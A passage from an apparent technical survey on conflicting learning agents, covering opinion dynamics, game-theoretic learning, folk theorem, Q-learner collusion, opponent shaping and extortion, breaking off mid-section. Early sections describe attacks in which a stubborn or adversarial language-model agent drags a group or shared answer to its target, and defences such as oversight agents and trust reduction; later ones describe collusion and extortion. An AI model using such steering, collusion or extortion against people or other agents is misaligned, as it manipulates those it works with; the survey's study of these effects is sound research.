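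For Llama-3.1-70B, anchors estimated this way explained on average 44% of the variance in the changes agents made in a discussion not used for the estimate, compared with about 5% for models without a hidden anchor. For gpt-oss-20b, the anchor model was less accurate than always predicting the average change. A helper that relied on such estimates could easily steer its partner to the wrong place.

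### Opinion models with members who never move

An agent that overwrites the shared answer on every turn resembles a stubborn member in models of opinion change. In the DeGroot model, each member of a group repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) defines a stubborn member as one whose opinion never changes, which in this model means it gives all the weight to its own opinion.

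If a connected group has one stubborn member, everyone eventually adopts that member's opinion. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) proves that if there are several, each of the other members ends at a weighted average of the stubborn members' initial opinions. The starting opinions of members with no stubbornness don't affect the result. In an example from the tutorial, a member between two stubborn ones settles exactly halfway. The shared answer is in a similar position when W and U pull it toward two fixed targets.

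The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows partial stubbornness by pulling each member some of the way back to its initial opinion in every round. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) use it in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* to study attacks on groups of language model agents. One fully stubborn agent can bring a group of agreeable agents all the way to its opinion, but partly stubborn agents keep some of their initial view. Suppose an agent gives 10% of the weight to its initial belief, 45% to its current one and 45% to that of an attacker that never moves. Its final belief is 18% its initial one and 82% the attacker's. In the shared-answer model, W keeps pulling towards its own target but lacks this protection, because it has no separate opinion that U can't overwrite.

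Studies disagree about how well these models describe discussions between language models. Abedini and colleagues report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matched their groups, across several language model families and two kinds of network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, found that the fit depended on the language model. They had groups of five agents discuss an invented person for 20 rounds. The DeGroot model fitted groups of DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly and groups of Mistral Large agents worst. The estimated weight on initial opinions averaged less than 20% for every language model. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), agents reached agreement, but the DeGroot model was right only 32% of the time about whether they would end up for, neutral or against,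 which is no better than guessing.

The predictions were probably poor because language models bring their own opinions to real topics. He and colleagues chose an invented person to avoid this. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted eight opinion models to groups of 30 agents that discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Adding stubbornness, a weight on each agent's initial opinion, barely improved the predictions, and the weight never exceeded 0.04. Adding a pull on all the agents towards a single opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

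Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, found a similar pull towards the model's own bias in conversations between two agents. Across six models and 12 topics, this pull explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single factor, although the partner's influence tended to be at least as strong in the two most capable models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. One agent can therefore get closer to its target than the other, even if it is no more persuasive, because its assigned position is closer to what the underlying model already favours.

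An agent that never changes its view may also fail to persuade the others. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing from a peer, then used the measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Fixing up to 10% of the agents at 95% confidence moved the group's final average by at most 0.15. If the other agents had averaged their confidence with that of a random peer, the same 10% would have moved the group roughly four fifths of the way to 95%.

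The fixed agents mostly prevented agreement. In groups based on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. This may be partly because the models often didn't average their views with their peers'. When two agents clearly disagreed, 5% to 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer's view. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

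Designers can also impose stubbornness on agents from outside. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a separate numerical layer that updates each agent's belief using the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The researchers set the stubbornness in advance and could recover it from the resulting conversations.

### Defences

Cosentino and colleagues propose three defences against one-sided outcomes but report no tests of them. One is to give all agents a shared objective, which shrinks the gap Δ and every error that depends on it. This helps when the agents conflict by accident, but an attacker has no reason to adopt the shared objective.

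Another option is to limit how unevenly and how strongly an agent can pull, in particular by keeping its curvature away from 1/η. The limit would have to be tight. In the one-number example, capping U's move at half the remaining distance per turn still leaves the answer at 9.09 after U's turn.

They also suggest limiting how far an untrusted agent can overwrite the shared answer, for instance by mixing its changes with a trusted baseline or by sending critical decisions to an oversight agent. If the system used the previous draft as the baseline and accepted only half of each change, an agent at full strength would again get 9.09. A baseline that stays fixed throughout the exchange would protect W better, but someone has to supply it.

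Abedini and colleagues tested related defences in larger groups. They let agents lower their trust in suspected attackers as a discussion went on, and report that this worked even when the attackers adapted. They prefer this to making every agent more stubborn, which also protects the group but makes agreement harder to reach.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested filters from classical control theory, which discard the most extreme values an agent receives before it updates. Without the filters, language model agents often failed to agree when some members behaved adversarially, even in groups where agreement was theoretically achievable. The filters restored agreement in groups where every agent could communicate with every other. In theory, tolerating B adversarial agents requires at least 3B + 1 agents in total, so a group needs four members to withstand one attacker, while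 two agents sharing a draft have no third agent to compare it with.

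## Do independent learners always settle?

Agents that revise one shared answer end near a compromise because each agent makes larger corrections the further the answer is from that agent's target. This stabilizing effect may be missing when each agent controls only its own action and learns from the results.

Suppose agent 1 chooses a number x and agent 2 a number y. Agent 1's payoff is xy and agent 2's is −xy, so each gains what the other loses. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0, since at any other value of y agent 1 would want to push x further and further in one direction. In each round, both agents move their own number a little in whichever direction raises their payoff:

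xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η xₜ

Squaring both equations and adding them gives xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²). The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) every round, and the agents spiral outwards. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. At η = 0.1 the distance doubles about every 140 rounds.

If the agents take turns instead, agent 2 responds to agent 1's new number, and xₜ₊₁ replaces xₜ in the equation for y. The quantity x² + y² + ηxy then never changes. For any η below 2, this keeps the agents on an ellipse around the equilibrium, which they circle without getting closer. With η = 1 they are back where they started after six rounds:

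| Round | Simultaneous steps (x, y) | Alternating steps (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (−2, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| 5 | (−4, 4) | (0, 1) |
| 6 | (0, 8) | (1, 0) |

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves a general version of this for games with many dimensions. It compares the agents to planets. With infinitely small steps, the pair would orbit the equilibrium at a fixed distance. A simultaneous step of any finite size follows the tangent and lands slightly outside the orbit, so the agents move farther from the equilibrium with each step.

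If x and y are probabilities, the spiral can't go on forever, and the average strategies can still approach equilibrium. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan and Iyengar (2025) proved that if players take small alternating steps in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, the error in the averages shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. Their numerical results suggest that simultaneous steps achieve only 1/√T.

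### Fictitious play

An agent can also learn by counting the other agent's past actions. In fictitious play, it plays a best response to the frequencies of those actions, as if the other agent were drawing them from a fixed distribution. This is a very simple form of belief-based learning, and the belief that the distribution is fixed is usually false because the other agent is learning too.

G. W. Brown proposed the procedure in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria of zero-sum games. Roughgarden (2017) recounts the later work in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that in two-player zero-sum games the agents' average payoffs converge to the value of the game, which is what each can guarantee itself. Her bound on the number of rounds was exponential in the number of actions. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that a polynomial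 number of rounds would be enough. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014, but only for cases where an adversary decides how the agents break ties.

Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play can fail to settle. Lloyd Shapley showed this in 1964 with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. In one version, agent 1 gets 1 if the two choices match, agent 2 gets 1 if its choice beats agent 1's, and otherwise both get 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each option with probability 1/3, which earns each 1/3 on average.

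In this example, both agents start with rock and keep their current action when another is equally good. Agent 2 soon switches to paper, which beats rock. Once paper is agent 2's most frequent choice, agent 1 switches to paper to match it. Agent 2 then moves to scissors, and the cycle continues through six pairs of actions. Each switch happens only after the new action overtakes the old one in the counts, and the counts keep growing. The stretches between switches last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds, and the ratio of each to the one before approaches 1.47. The frequencies therefore never settle, as in the lengthening cycles described earlier.

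As a pair, the agents do better in this cycle than at the equilibrium they fail to reach. Exactly one of them gets 1 in each round, so their combined total is 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

### Regret and correlated equilibria

Failing to reach a Nash equilibrium doesn't mean that an agent has learned nothing. Regret measures how well it did against what the other agent actually played. If agent 1 plays aₜ in round t and agent 2 plays bₜ, agent 1's external regret over T rounds is

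(1/T) [ maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ) ],

the average amount it would have gained by playing the best single action throughout. Swap regret allows finer changes of mind, such as "whenever I played rock, I should have played paper". It is the largest average gain from any rule f that replaces each action a with f(a):

(1/T) max_f Σ [ u(f(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ) ].

A rule that replaces everything with one action is allowed, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

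Simple methods drive external regret toward zero. In the exponential weights algorithm, an agent gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff that action would have earned so far, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. With n actions and well-chosen parameters, the agent's expected regret after T rounds is at most proportional to √(log n / T), whatever the other agent does. Roughgarden shows that when both agents use this algorithm, they are playing a smoothed version of fictitious play, in which actions with nearly equal payoffs get nearly equal probabilities.

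The history of play can be treated as a distribution in which each pair of actions has a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it occurred. An agent's external regret is exactly what it would gain, on average, by always playing its best fixed action instead of following this distribution. If no agent could gain this way, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so when every agent has low regret, the distribution is close to one. With exponential weights, getting within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to (log n)/ε².

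Vanishing swap regret leads to a correlated equilibrium, which is a stronger condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium. Roughgarden's example is a traffic light at a crossing where two drivers meet. Going alone is worth 1 to a driver, stopping is worth 0, and crashing is worth -5. The light picks one driver at random to go and signals the other to stop. After seeing their own signal, each driver does best to obey it, given that the other obeys. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent only has to prefer obeying before it sees its signal. Independent random choices can't reproduce the light's distribution, since two drivers who each go half the time would sometimes crash.

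Learning agents have no traffic light, but their shared history can play the same role. Suppose the agents in Shapley's game repeatedly cycle through the six pairs of actions, one round each. Each agent earns 1/2 per round on average. Agent 1 plays rock against rock and paper equally often, so it would have earned the same amount by replacing every rock with paper, and nothing by replacing every rock with scissors. The same holds for its other actions and for agent 2. Both agents therefore have zero swap regret, and the history is a correlated equilibrium even though their actions never stop changing.

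In the xy game, Bailey and colleagues prove that agent 1's total regret against any fixed number x is at most (x₀ − x)²/η, where x₀ is its starting point and payoffs are counted after every turn. This bound holds whatever agent 2 does and doesn't grow over time, so the average regret also goes to zero here, even while the agents circle.

Methods designed to reach correlated equilibria can also be unstable in practice. In regret matching, an agent switches from its last action to another with a probability proportional to how much better it would have done by making that replacement in the past. If every agent uses this method, the history of play converges to the set of correlated equilibria. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, ran it on Matching Pennies and found that even averages over 200 rounds stayed quite unstable.

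In some games, low regret does guarantee that play settles. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating against the same move by the other agent, so an agent that cooperates in a tenth of the rounds has a regret of at least 0.1. If both agents' regrets approach zero, the share of rounds in which they cooperate must too. Regret is calculated with the other agent's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that cooperating now would have made the other agent cooperate later. The same omission matters when judging sellers that learn to set prices.

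### Private payoffs

Agents with different goals often don't know each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no learning rule can always reach equilibrium without this knowledge. They call a rule uncoupled if an agent's adjustment can depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on others' payoffs. Gradient steps and fictitious play are both uncoupled. The theorem also covers rules that sometimes move an agent towards worse payoffs.

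The proof uses three agents in a ring, each with two actions. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. Agent i gets aᵢ if it plays its first action while the next agent plays its second, 1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they match. All three can't differ from the next, so the only equilibrium is random. Let xᵢ be the probability of agent i's first action. Agent 3 is willing to randomise only if both its actions pay the same, which requires a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, or

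x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃).

Agent 1's equilibrium strategy depends on agent 3's payoff, not its own. When all the a's are 1, everyone plays 1/2. If a₃ rises to 1.1, agent 1 has to play about 0.524, while the other two stay at 1/2.

Suppose some smooth uncoupled rule always led to equilibrium. In the game with a₃ = 1.1, agent 1 must then stay at 0.524 when the others are at 1/2. Agent 1's own payoffs are the same in the original game, so it must stay at 0.524 there too. This argument works for every value of a₃ near 1, so in the original game agent 1 stays where it is whenever it is slightly away from 1/2 and the others are at 1/2. By symmetry, the same is true of agents 2 and 3.

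To see whether the equilibrium attracts nearby strategies, we can use a matrix of how each agent's speed changes with each agent's position. The diagonal entries describe how each agent reacts to its own displacement, and all three are zero. Their sum, the trace, is therefore zero, and it equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. An equilibrium attracts at a steady rate only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible here because the real parts sum to zero. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) set out this argument step by step in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*. They describe the three agents' problem as an inability to distinguish their game from nearby ones with a different equilibrium.

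The xy game has the same flaw. Agent 1's step depends only on y, so nothing brings x back when it drifts. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) point out in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that ordinary gradient learning has zero trace at every equilibrium in which every action has positive probability.

Hart and Mas-Colell also give an example with two agents, who each choose a point in a disc, so the theorem doesn't depend on having three. The proof does need the rule to be smooth and deterministic, and to depend only on the current strategies. The theorem also explains why correlated equilibria are easier to reach. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that coordination has to come in somewhere, "either in the equilibrium concept or in the dynamic".

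### Open payoffs

Some difficulty remains even when agents disclose their goals and so know each other's payoffs, as *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows. The theorem covers any continuous, deterministic rule that takes the agents from one pair of strategies to the next and keeps them at an equilibrium once they are there, even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs and coordinates all the agents' moves.

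The proof uses a two-player game with three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop. Suppose a learning rule led to this loop from every starting point. Under the proof's definition of convergence, there must then be a function, like height, that decreases along every path outside the loop and has the same lowest value everywhere on it. The points where the function is at or just above that value form a thin tube around the loop. This tube has a hole through the middle, but the set of all strategy pairs has no hole. A topological quantity called the Conley index must be the same whether it is calculated from the tube or from the full set. The two calculations give different results, so no such rule exists.

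Milionis and colleagues accept the objection that the game is degenerate. Its loop of equilibria depends on exact ties between payoffs, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop into isolated points. For non-degenerate games, they give a rule that works by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) also extends the theorem to approximate equilibria, where ties matter less. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the extension holds for tolerances up to about 0.09, and the games it covers are no longer vanishingly rare. But it assumes that agents stop at every approximate equilibrium, which is a strong assumption when a learner could still gain a little by moving.

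Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that the definition of convergence is also demanding. If convergence only means that every path ends at an equilibrium, walking straight to a chosen equilibrium works in every game, including the one with the loop. It fails the stricter definition because some paths lead from one point on the loop to another, and the height can't fall between two equally low points.

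An agent that could name an equilibrium in advance would not need to learn one. Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise by asking how hard it is to compute a single step. If agents could compute which way to walk from any point in polynomial time, one step would give them a line containing an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show how to search a line for equilibria in polynomial time, so the agents could find an equilibrium of any game in polynomial time. This would mean that P = PPAD, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time and PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. Most computer scientists think these classes differ.

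They prove similar results for two other cases. The first is a more elaborate rule that divides the strategies into regions, each with its own equilibrium. If its steps could be computed quickly, NP would equal RP, which is also unlikely. The second is any convergent rule whose steps and falling height can both be computed quickly. The existence of such a rule would imply that PPAD equals a smaller class, CLS.

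Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the existence of a convergent rule with quickly computable steps would imply P = PPAD, but they show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to establish this. Such a rule could still need exponentially many steps, so the difficulty of finding an equilibrium doesn't directly rule one out.

In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) propose the chain recurrent set as an alternative to Nash equilibria for describing where learning leads. The set contains every point that the process can return to with arbitrarily small nudges, and every deterministic process of this kind ends up there. But the prediction can be very weak. When the agents in the xy game take turns, every orbit returns to its starting point or comes arbitrarily close to it, so the set is the whole plane and the prediction excludes no outcome.

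### Learners that do settle

The impossibility theorems say that no rule of a certain kind works in every game. Many rules work in particular families of games.

In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever any agent benefits from changing its own action. Suppose two delivery firms each choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes if one firm uses it and 20 if both do, while road B takes 15 and 25. Each firm would like road A to itself, so their goals conflict. If both start on A and one moves to B, its time falls from 20 to 15 and the other's from 20 to 10. Neither can then save time by switching. With finitely many combinations of actions, the function can't keep rising, so improvements made one at a time must end at a pure equilibrium, in which no agent randomises.

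Timing still matters. If both firms respond at once, they both move to B, find it worse, both move back to A, and keep repeating the cycle. A little inertia solves the problem, because if each firm responds only with some probability in each round and otherwise stays where it is, sooner or later just one of them will move.

Potential games are rare, but inertia helps in many more games. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) studied games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. They found that when there are many more agents than actions per agent, best responses with inertia lead to a pure equilibrium in all but a small fraction of these games, and that this fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of agents. The result is less reassuring for two agents with many actions each, because the property behind it fails in a share of games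 that doesn't shrink to zero. Johnston and colleagues also don't say how long convergence takes.

Random search can cover the remaining games that have a pure equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that random experimentation is enough if agents remember the last two rounds. Under one such rule, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Once the agents have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they all keep repeating it. Until then, at least one agent keeps experimenting, and eventually they play an equilibrium twice in a row by chance. The agents don't need to know each other's payoffs, but this process is closer to random search than to learning.

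Memory can also help without randomness. An agent can extrapolate, treating the latest change in its situation as likely to continue. In the xy game, agent 1 would respond to 2yₜ − yₜ₋₁ instead of yₜ, and agent 2 would do the same with x. This turns each step slightly inwards. With η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), extrapolating agents are within 0.015 of the equilibrium after 20 rounds. Without extrapolation, simultaneous steps of the same size would leave them about 9.3 away.

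Bailey and colleagues note that learning rules of this type, known as optimistic methods, are among those whose actual play converges in zero-sum games. Another is the extragradient method, in which agents take a trial step, see which way they would want to move from there, and then move in that direction from the original point. Convergence can still be slow, since the rule for which Cai and colleagues found exponentially long waits is an optimistic method.

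Toonsi and Shamma studied the limits of such memory in higher-order learning, where an agent keeps extra variables that summarise past payoffs. They show that for any isolated equilibrium in which every action has some probability, some higher-order version of gradient learning reaches it from nearby starting points, even if the payoffs change slightly. But for every such version, there is a game with a single equilibrium that it fails to reach. Their counterexample is a rescaled form of the three-agent ring. A designer can therefore choose a suitable rule for a known game, but can't be sure that a rule chosen before the game is known will work.

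### The number of rounds

Even rules that are certain to reach an equilibrium may take too long to be useful. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) proves lower bounds that apply to every uncoupled rule, including those with memory and randomness. For some fixed tolerance ε, two agents who each have N actions need at least N^c rounds to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in the worst case, for some positive constant c. With n agents and two actions each, the number of rounds needed is at least exponential in n.

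Babichenko and Rubinstein treat repeated play as a form of communication. Each agent starts out knowing only its own payoffs, and each round it reveals its choice among N actions, or about log N bits of information. If agents could always reach an equilibrium in a few rounds, they could also find one by exchanging a few messages. They construct games in which a few messages are not enough, even if both agents are honest and have unlimited computing power. This lower bound on the number of rounds therefore doesn't depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ PPAD.

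Coarse correlated equilibria are far quicker to reach than Nash equilibria. Squaring the number of actions n only doubles the (log n)/ε² rounds that exponential weights need, but it squares the lower bound for Nash equilibria. Very rough Nash equilibria are also easier to reach. Babichenko and Rubinstein cite a protocol that needs very little communication if each agent's payoff may be up to about 0.38 below that of its best response, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The lower bound hardly matters for two agents with a handful of actions, but it matters more when an action is a whole bidding strategy or a long list of prices, because the number of actions then grows exponentially with the number of separate decisions.

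## Which outcome do they reach when many are stable?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a great many equilibria, with widely different payoffs. In some, both agents get 3 a round. In others, both get 1, or one gets more than 4 while the other gets barely more than 1.

### The folk theorem

An agent's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the other agent tries to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this is 1, because the worst agent 2 can do to agent 1 is defect, and agent 1 then gets 1 by defecting too. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the four outcomes produces it. By the folk theorem, every feasible pair that gives each agent more than its minimax payoff results from some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, as long as the agents discount the future little enough.

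Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) give a short proof in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. The agents follow a pattern of play that produces the desired payoffs. If one departs from the pattern, the other holds it to its minimax payoff forever. Departing brings a gain for one round and a loss in every round after that, so a patient agent stays with the pattern.

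The best-known strategy of this type is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects in every later round. Suppose both agents use it. On the scale of a single round, continuing to cooperate is worth 3. An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worth 5(1 − δ) + δ. Cooperation therefore holds when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

that is, when δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.4 defecting is worth 3.4 and cooperation breaks down. At δ = 0.9 it is worth only 1.4.

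The same threat can hold other patterns in place:

| Pattern | Average payoffs per round | Stable when δ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | 0 |
| The agents take turns defecting while the other cooperates | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 always cooperates, agent 2 only every other round | 1.5, 4 | about 0.84 |

Patience makes both cooperation and lopsided deals possible. In the last row, agent 1 accepts regular exploitation because 1.5 is better than the 1 it would get after a breakdown.

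A threat only works if the agent making it would want to carry it out. Grim trigger meets this condition because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round. In other games, keeping the offender's payoff low may also hurt the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that the theorem still holds for two agents, who can punish each other for a limited time and then return to the original pattern. For three or more agents, they add a condition on the payoffs that ensures the agents can reward whoever carried out a punishment.

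The theorem also requires that the game be infinite or have an uncertain end. If both agents know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Slight doubt about whether the other agent is rational can restore cooperation in long finite games. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that, depending on the kind of irrationality the agents suspect, this doubt can support practically any outcome that the infinite game allows, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible outcomes.

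The folk theorem identifies which outcomes can last once agents have reached them. Learning agents start with other behavior, and which stable outcome they reach depends on how their behavior changes as they learn.

### Why selfish learners drift towards defection

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) explain how agents come to defect. In their version of the dilemma, cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent a larger benefit b. Each agent cooperates with probability p if the other has just cooperated and q if the other has just defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the agent reciprocates.

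Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which the agents cooperate in the long run. Agent 2's share is x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, so agent 1's average payoff is

b x₂ − c x₁ = b q₂ + (b r₂ − c) x₁.

Agent 1 gains by cooperating more only if r₂ is greater than c/b. If c is half of b and agent 2's p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r₂ exceeds 1/2 only one time in eight. In the other cases, agent 1 learns to cooperate less, lowering both its p and its q. Once its p is below c/b, its reciprocity is too, and agent 2 can no longer gain by cooperating either. Each agent treats the other's current strategy as fixed, so neither takes into account that its own changes lead the other to defect.

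Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 such learners, each adjusting to the whole population at once. They ended in unconditional defection when all of them learned at the same speed, but in generous tit-for-tat when their speeds varied widely. Generous tit-for-tat almost always returns cooperation and forgives some defections, about half of them in this case. Cooperation recovered because some slow learners had started out highly reciprocal and stayed that way after the fast learners had stopped forgiving anyone. Their presence made cooperation worthwhile again.

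Two agents on their own can't rely on this effect. Adding a little random noise to the updates also led a population of equally fast learners to cooperate, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. Letting agents choose their partners is another remedy, but two agents that have to deal with each other can't use it. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that partner choice promotes cooperation under some well-known rules. It also proves that cooperation can emerge in a population that starts from defection only if its members vary.

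### When Q-learners cooperate

Some pairs of simple learners do reach cooperation. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates, for each situation and action, the total discounted payoff that will follow. After each round, it moves the estimate for the action it just took a fraction α of the way towards the payoff it received plus δ times the highest estimate for the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it explores by taking the other one.

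Without memory of past rounds, a Q-learner can't punish a defection, but it may cooperate anyway. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), memoryless learners moved in and out of cooperation if its rewards were large enough. When the estimated value of cooperating fell below that of defecting, both agents defected, received low rewards, and soon returned to cooperating. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), by contrast, the learners often escaped mutual defection within 10,000 rounds but cooperated only briefly. During the disorder that followed, their estimates fell so far that they got stuck in another long stretch of defection.

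Learners that remember the previous round can do better. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied two copies of an agent that share one table. The three policies that can be stable in this setting are always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the copies can start by always defecting and end up playing Pavlov if their initial estimates are optimistic in the right way and both α and ε are small.

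The copies begin by defecting every round, and their estimate for defecting falls towards its true, low value. If their initial estimate for cooperating is higher than that value, they eventually try cooperating. Because they share a table, they switch in the same round and both receive the payoff for mutual cooperation. At first they alternate, defecting after each cooperative round. This lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation until it falls below the estimate for cooperating. From then on they cooperate in every round, apart from occasional exploration.

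The agents learn to cooperate in large part because they share a table. An agent that tried cooperating alone would get the worst payoff and learn not to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues say that their proof depends on self-play, though they point to earlier simulations in which separate learners also cooperated most of the time. In runs of 2,000 rounds, cooperation was common when α and the exploration rate ε were small, and it never appeared at ε = 0.2.

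Their result also doesn't cover the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. An agent that defects against Pavlov gains 2 at once, then loses 2 in the next round, when both agents defect, before they cooperate again. The later loss is discounted to 2δ, which is less than 2 for any discount factor δ below 1, so the agent still gains by defecting. If the reward for defecting alone were 4 instead of 5, the loss would outweigh the gain for any δ above 1/2.

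These cases suggest that a designer's small choices can decide the outcome. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports a study of two Q-learners in which the learning rate and discount factor determined whether they reached high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which reinforcement learning leads self-interested agents to cooperate, and finds that they must value the future over short-term temptation. Patience is necessary, as the folk theorem would suggest, but the starting estimates and the amount of exploration also matter.

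### Anticipating how the other agent will learn

The learners so far treat the other agent as part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account that its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The approach began with LOLA, introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

Write θ¹ and θ² for the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and V¹ and V² for their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA learner instead raises

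V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇V²(θ¹, θ²).

Here Δθ² is the next step agent 2 would take by following the gradient of its own payoff with respect to θ². This step depends on θ¹, so agent 1 can alter it. In Wolfe and Plotkin's game, agent 2 learns to cooperate more if agent 1's reciprocity exceeds c/b. An ordinary learner ignores this effect, whereas a LOLA learner counts the extra cooperation as a benefit of reciprocity. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that two LOLA learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learn a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

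*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's main weaknesses: it assumes the opponent's learning rule is known, considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's updates, and relies on second-order derivatives that are noisy to estimate. A LOLA agent also needs the opponent's parameters, or a model of them built from the opponent's play. When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner.

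Later methods relax some of these assumptions. *LOQA* (2024) describes two such methods. COLA is meant to remove the inconsistency between two LOLA learners, and SOS blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees. LOQA itself assumes that the opponent estimates the value of each action and takes the better ones with higher probability, according to a fixed formula. Those values depend on how agent 1 plays, so agent 1 can influence the opponent through them without simulating a learning step. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) builds on this idea and reduces it to its basic components.

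M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping) learns from experience how its behaviour changes the opponent. In the procedure that *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes, the two agents play a series of games, and the opponent updates its strategy after each one. The shaping agent remembers the earlier games but updates its own strategy only after the whole series. It needs many series to practise on and an opponent that learns faster than it does, but it doesn't need access to the opponent's parameters or learning rule.

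### Extortion

An agent that can shape a learner can steer it towards an unfair outcome. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that guarantee one agent a larger share of any gains, whatever the other does. In their main example, agent 1's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times agent 2's, a multiple they call the extortion factor.

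To enforce it, agent 1 only has to choose the right probability of cooperating after each outcome:

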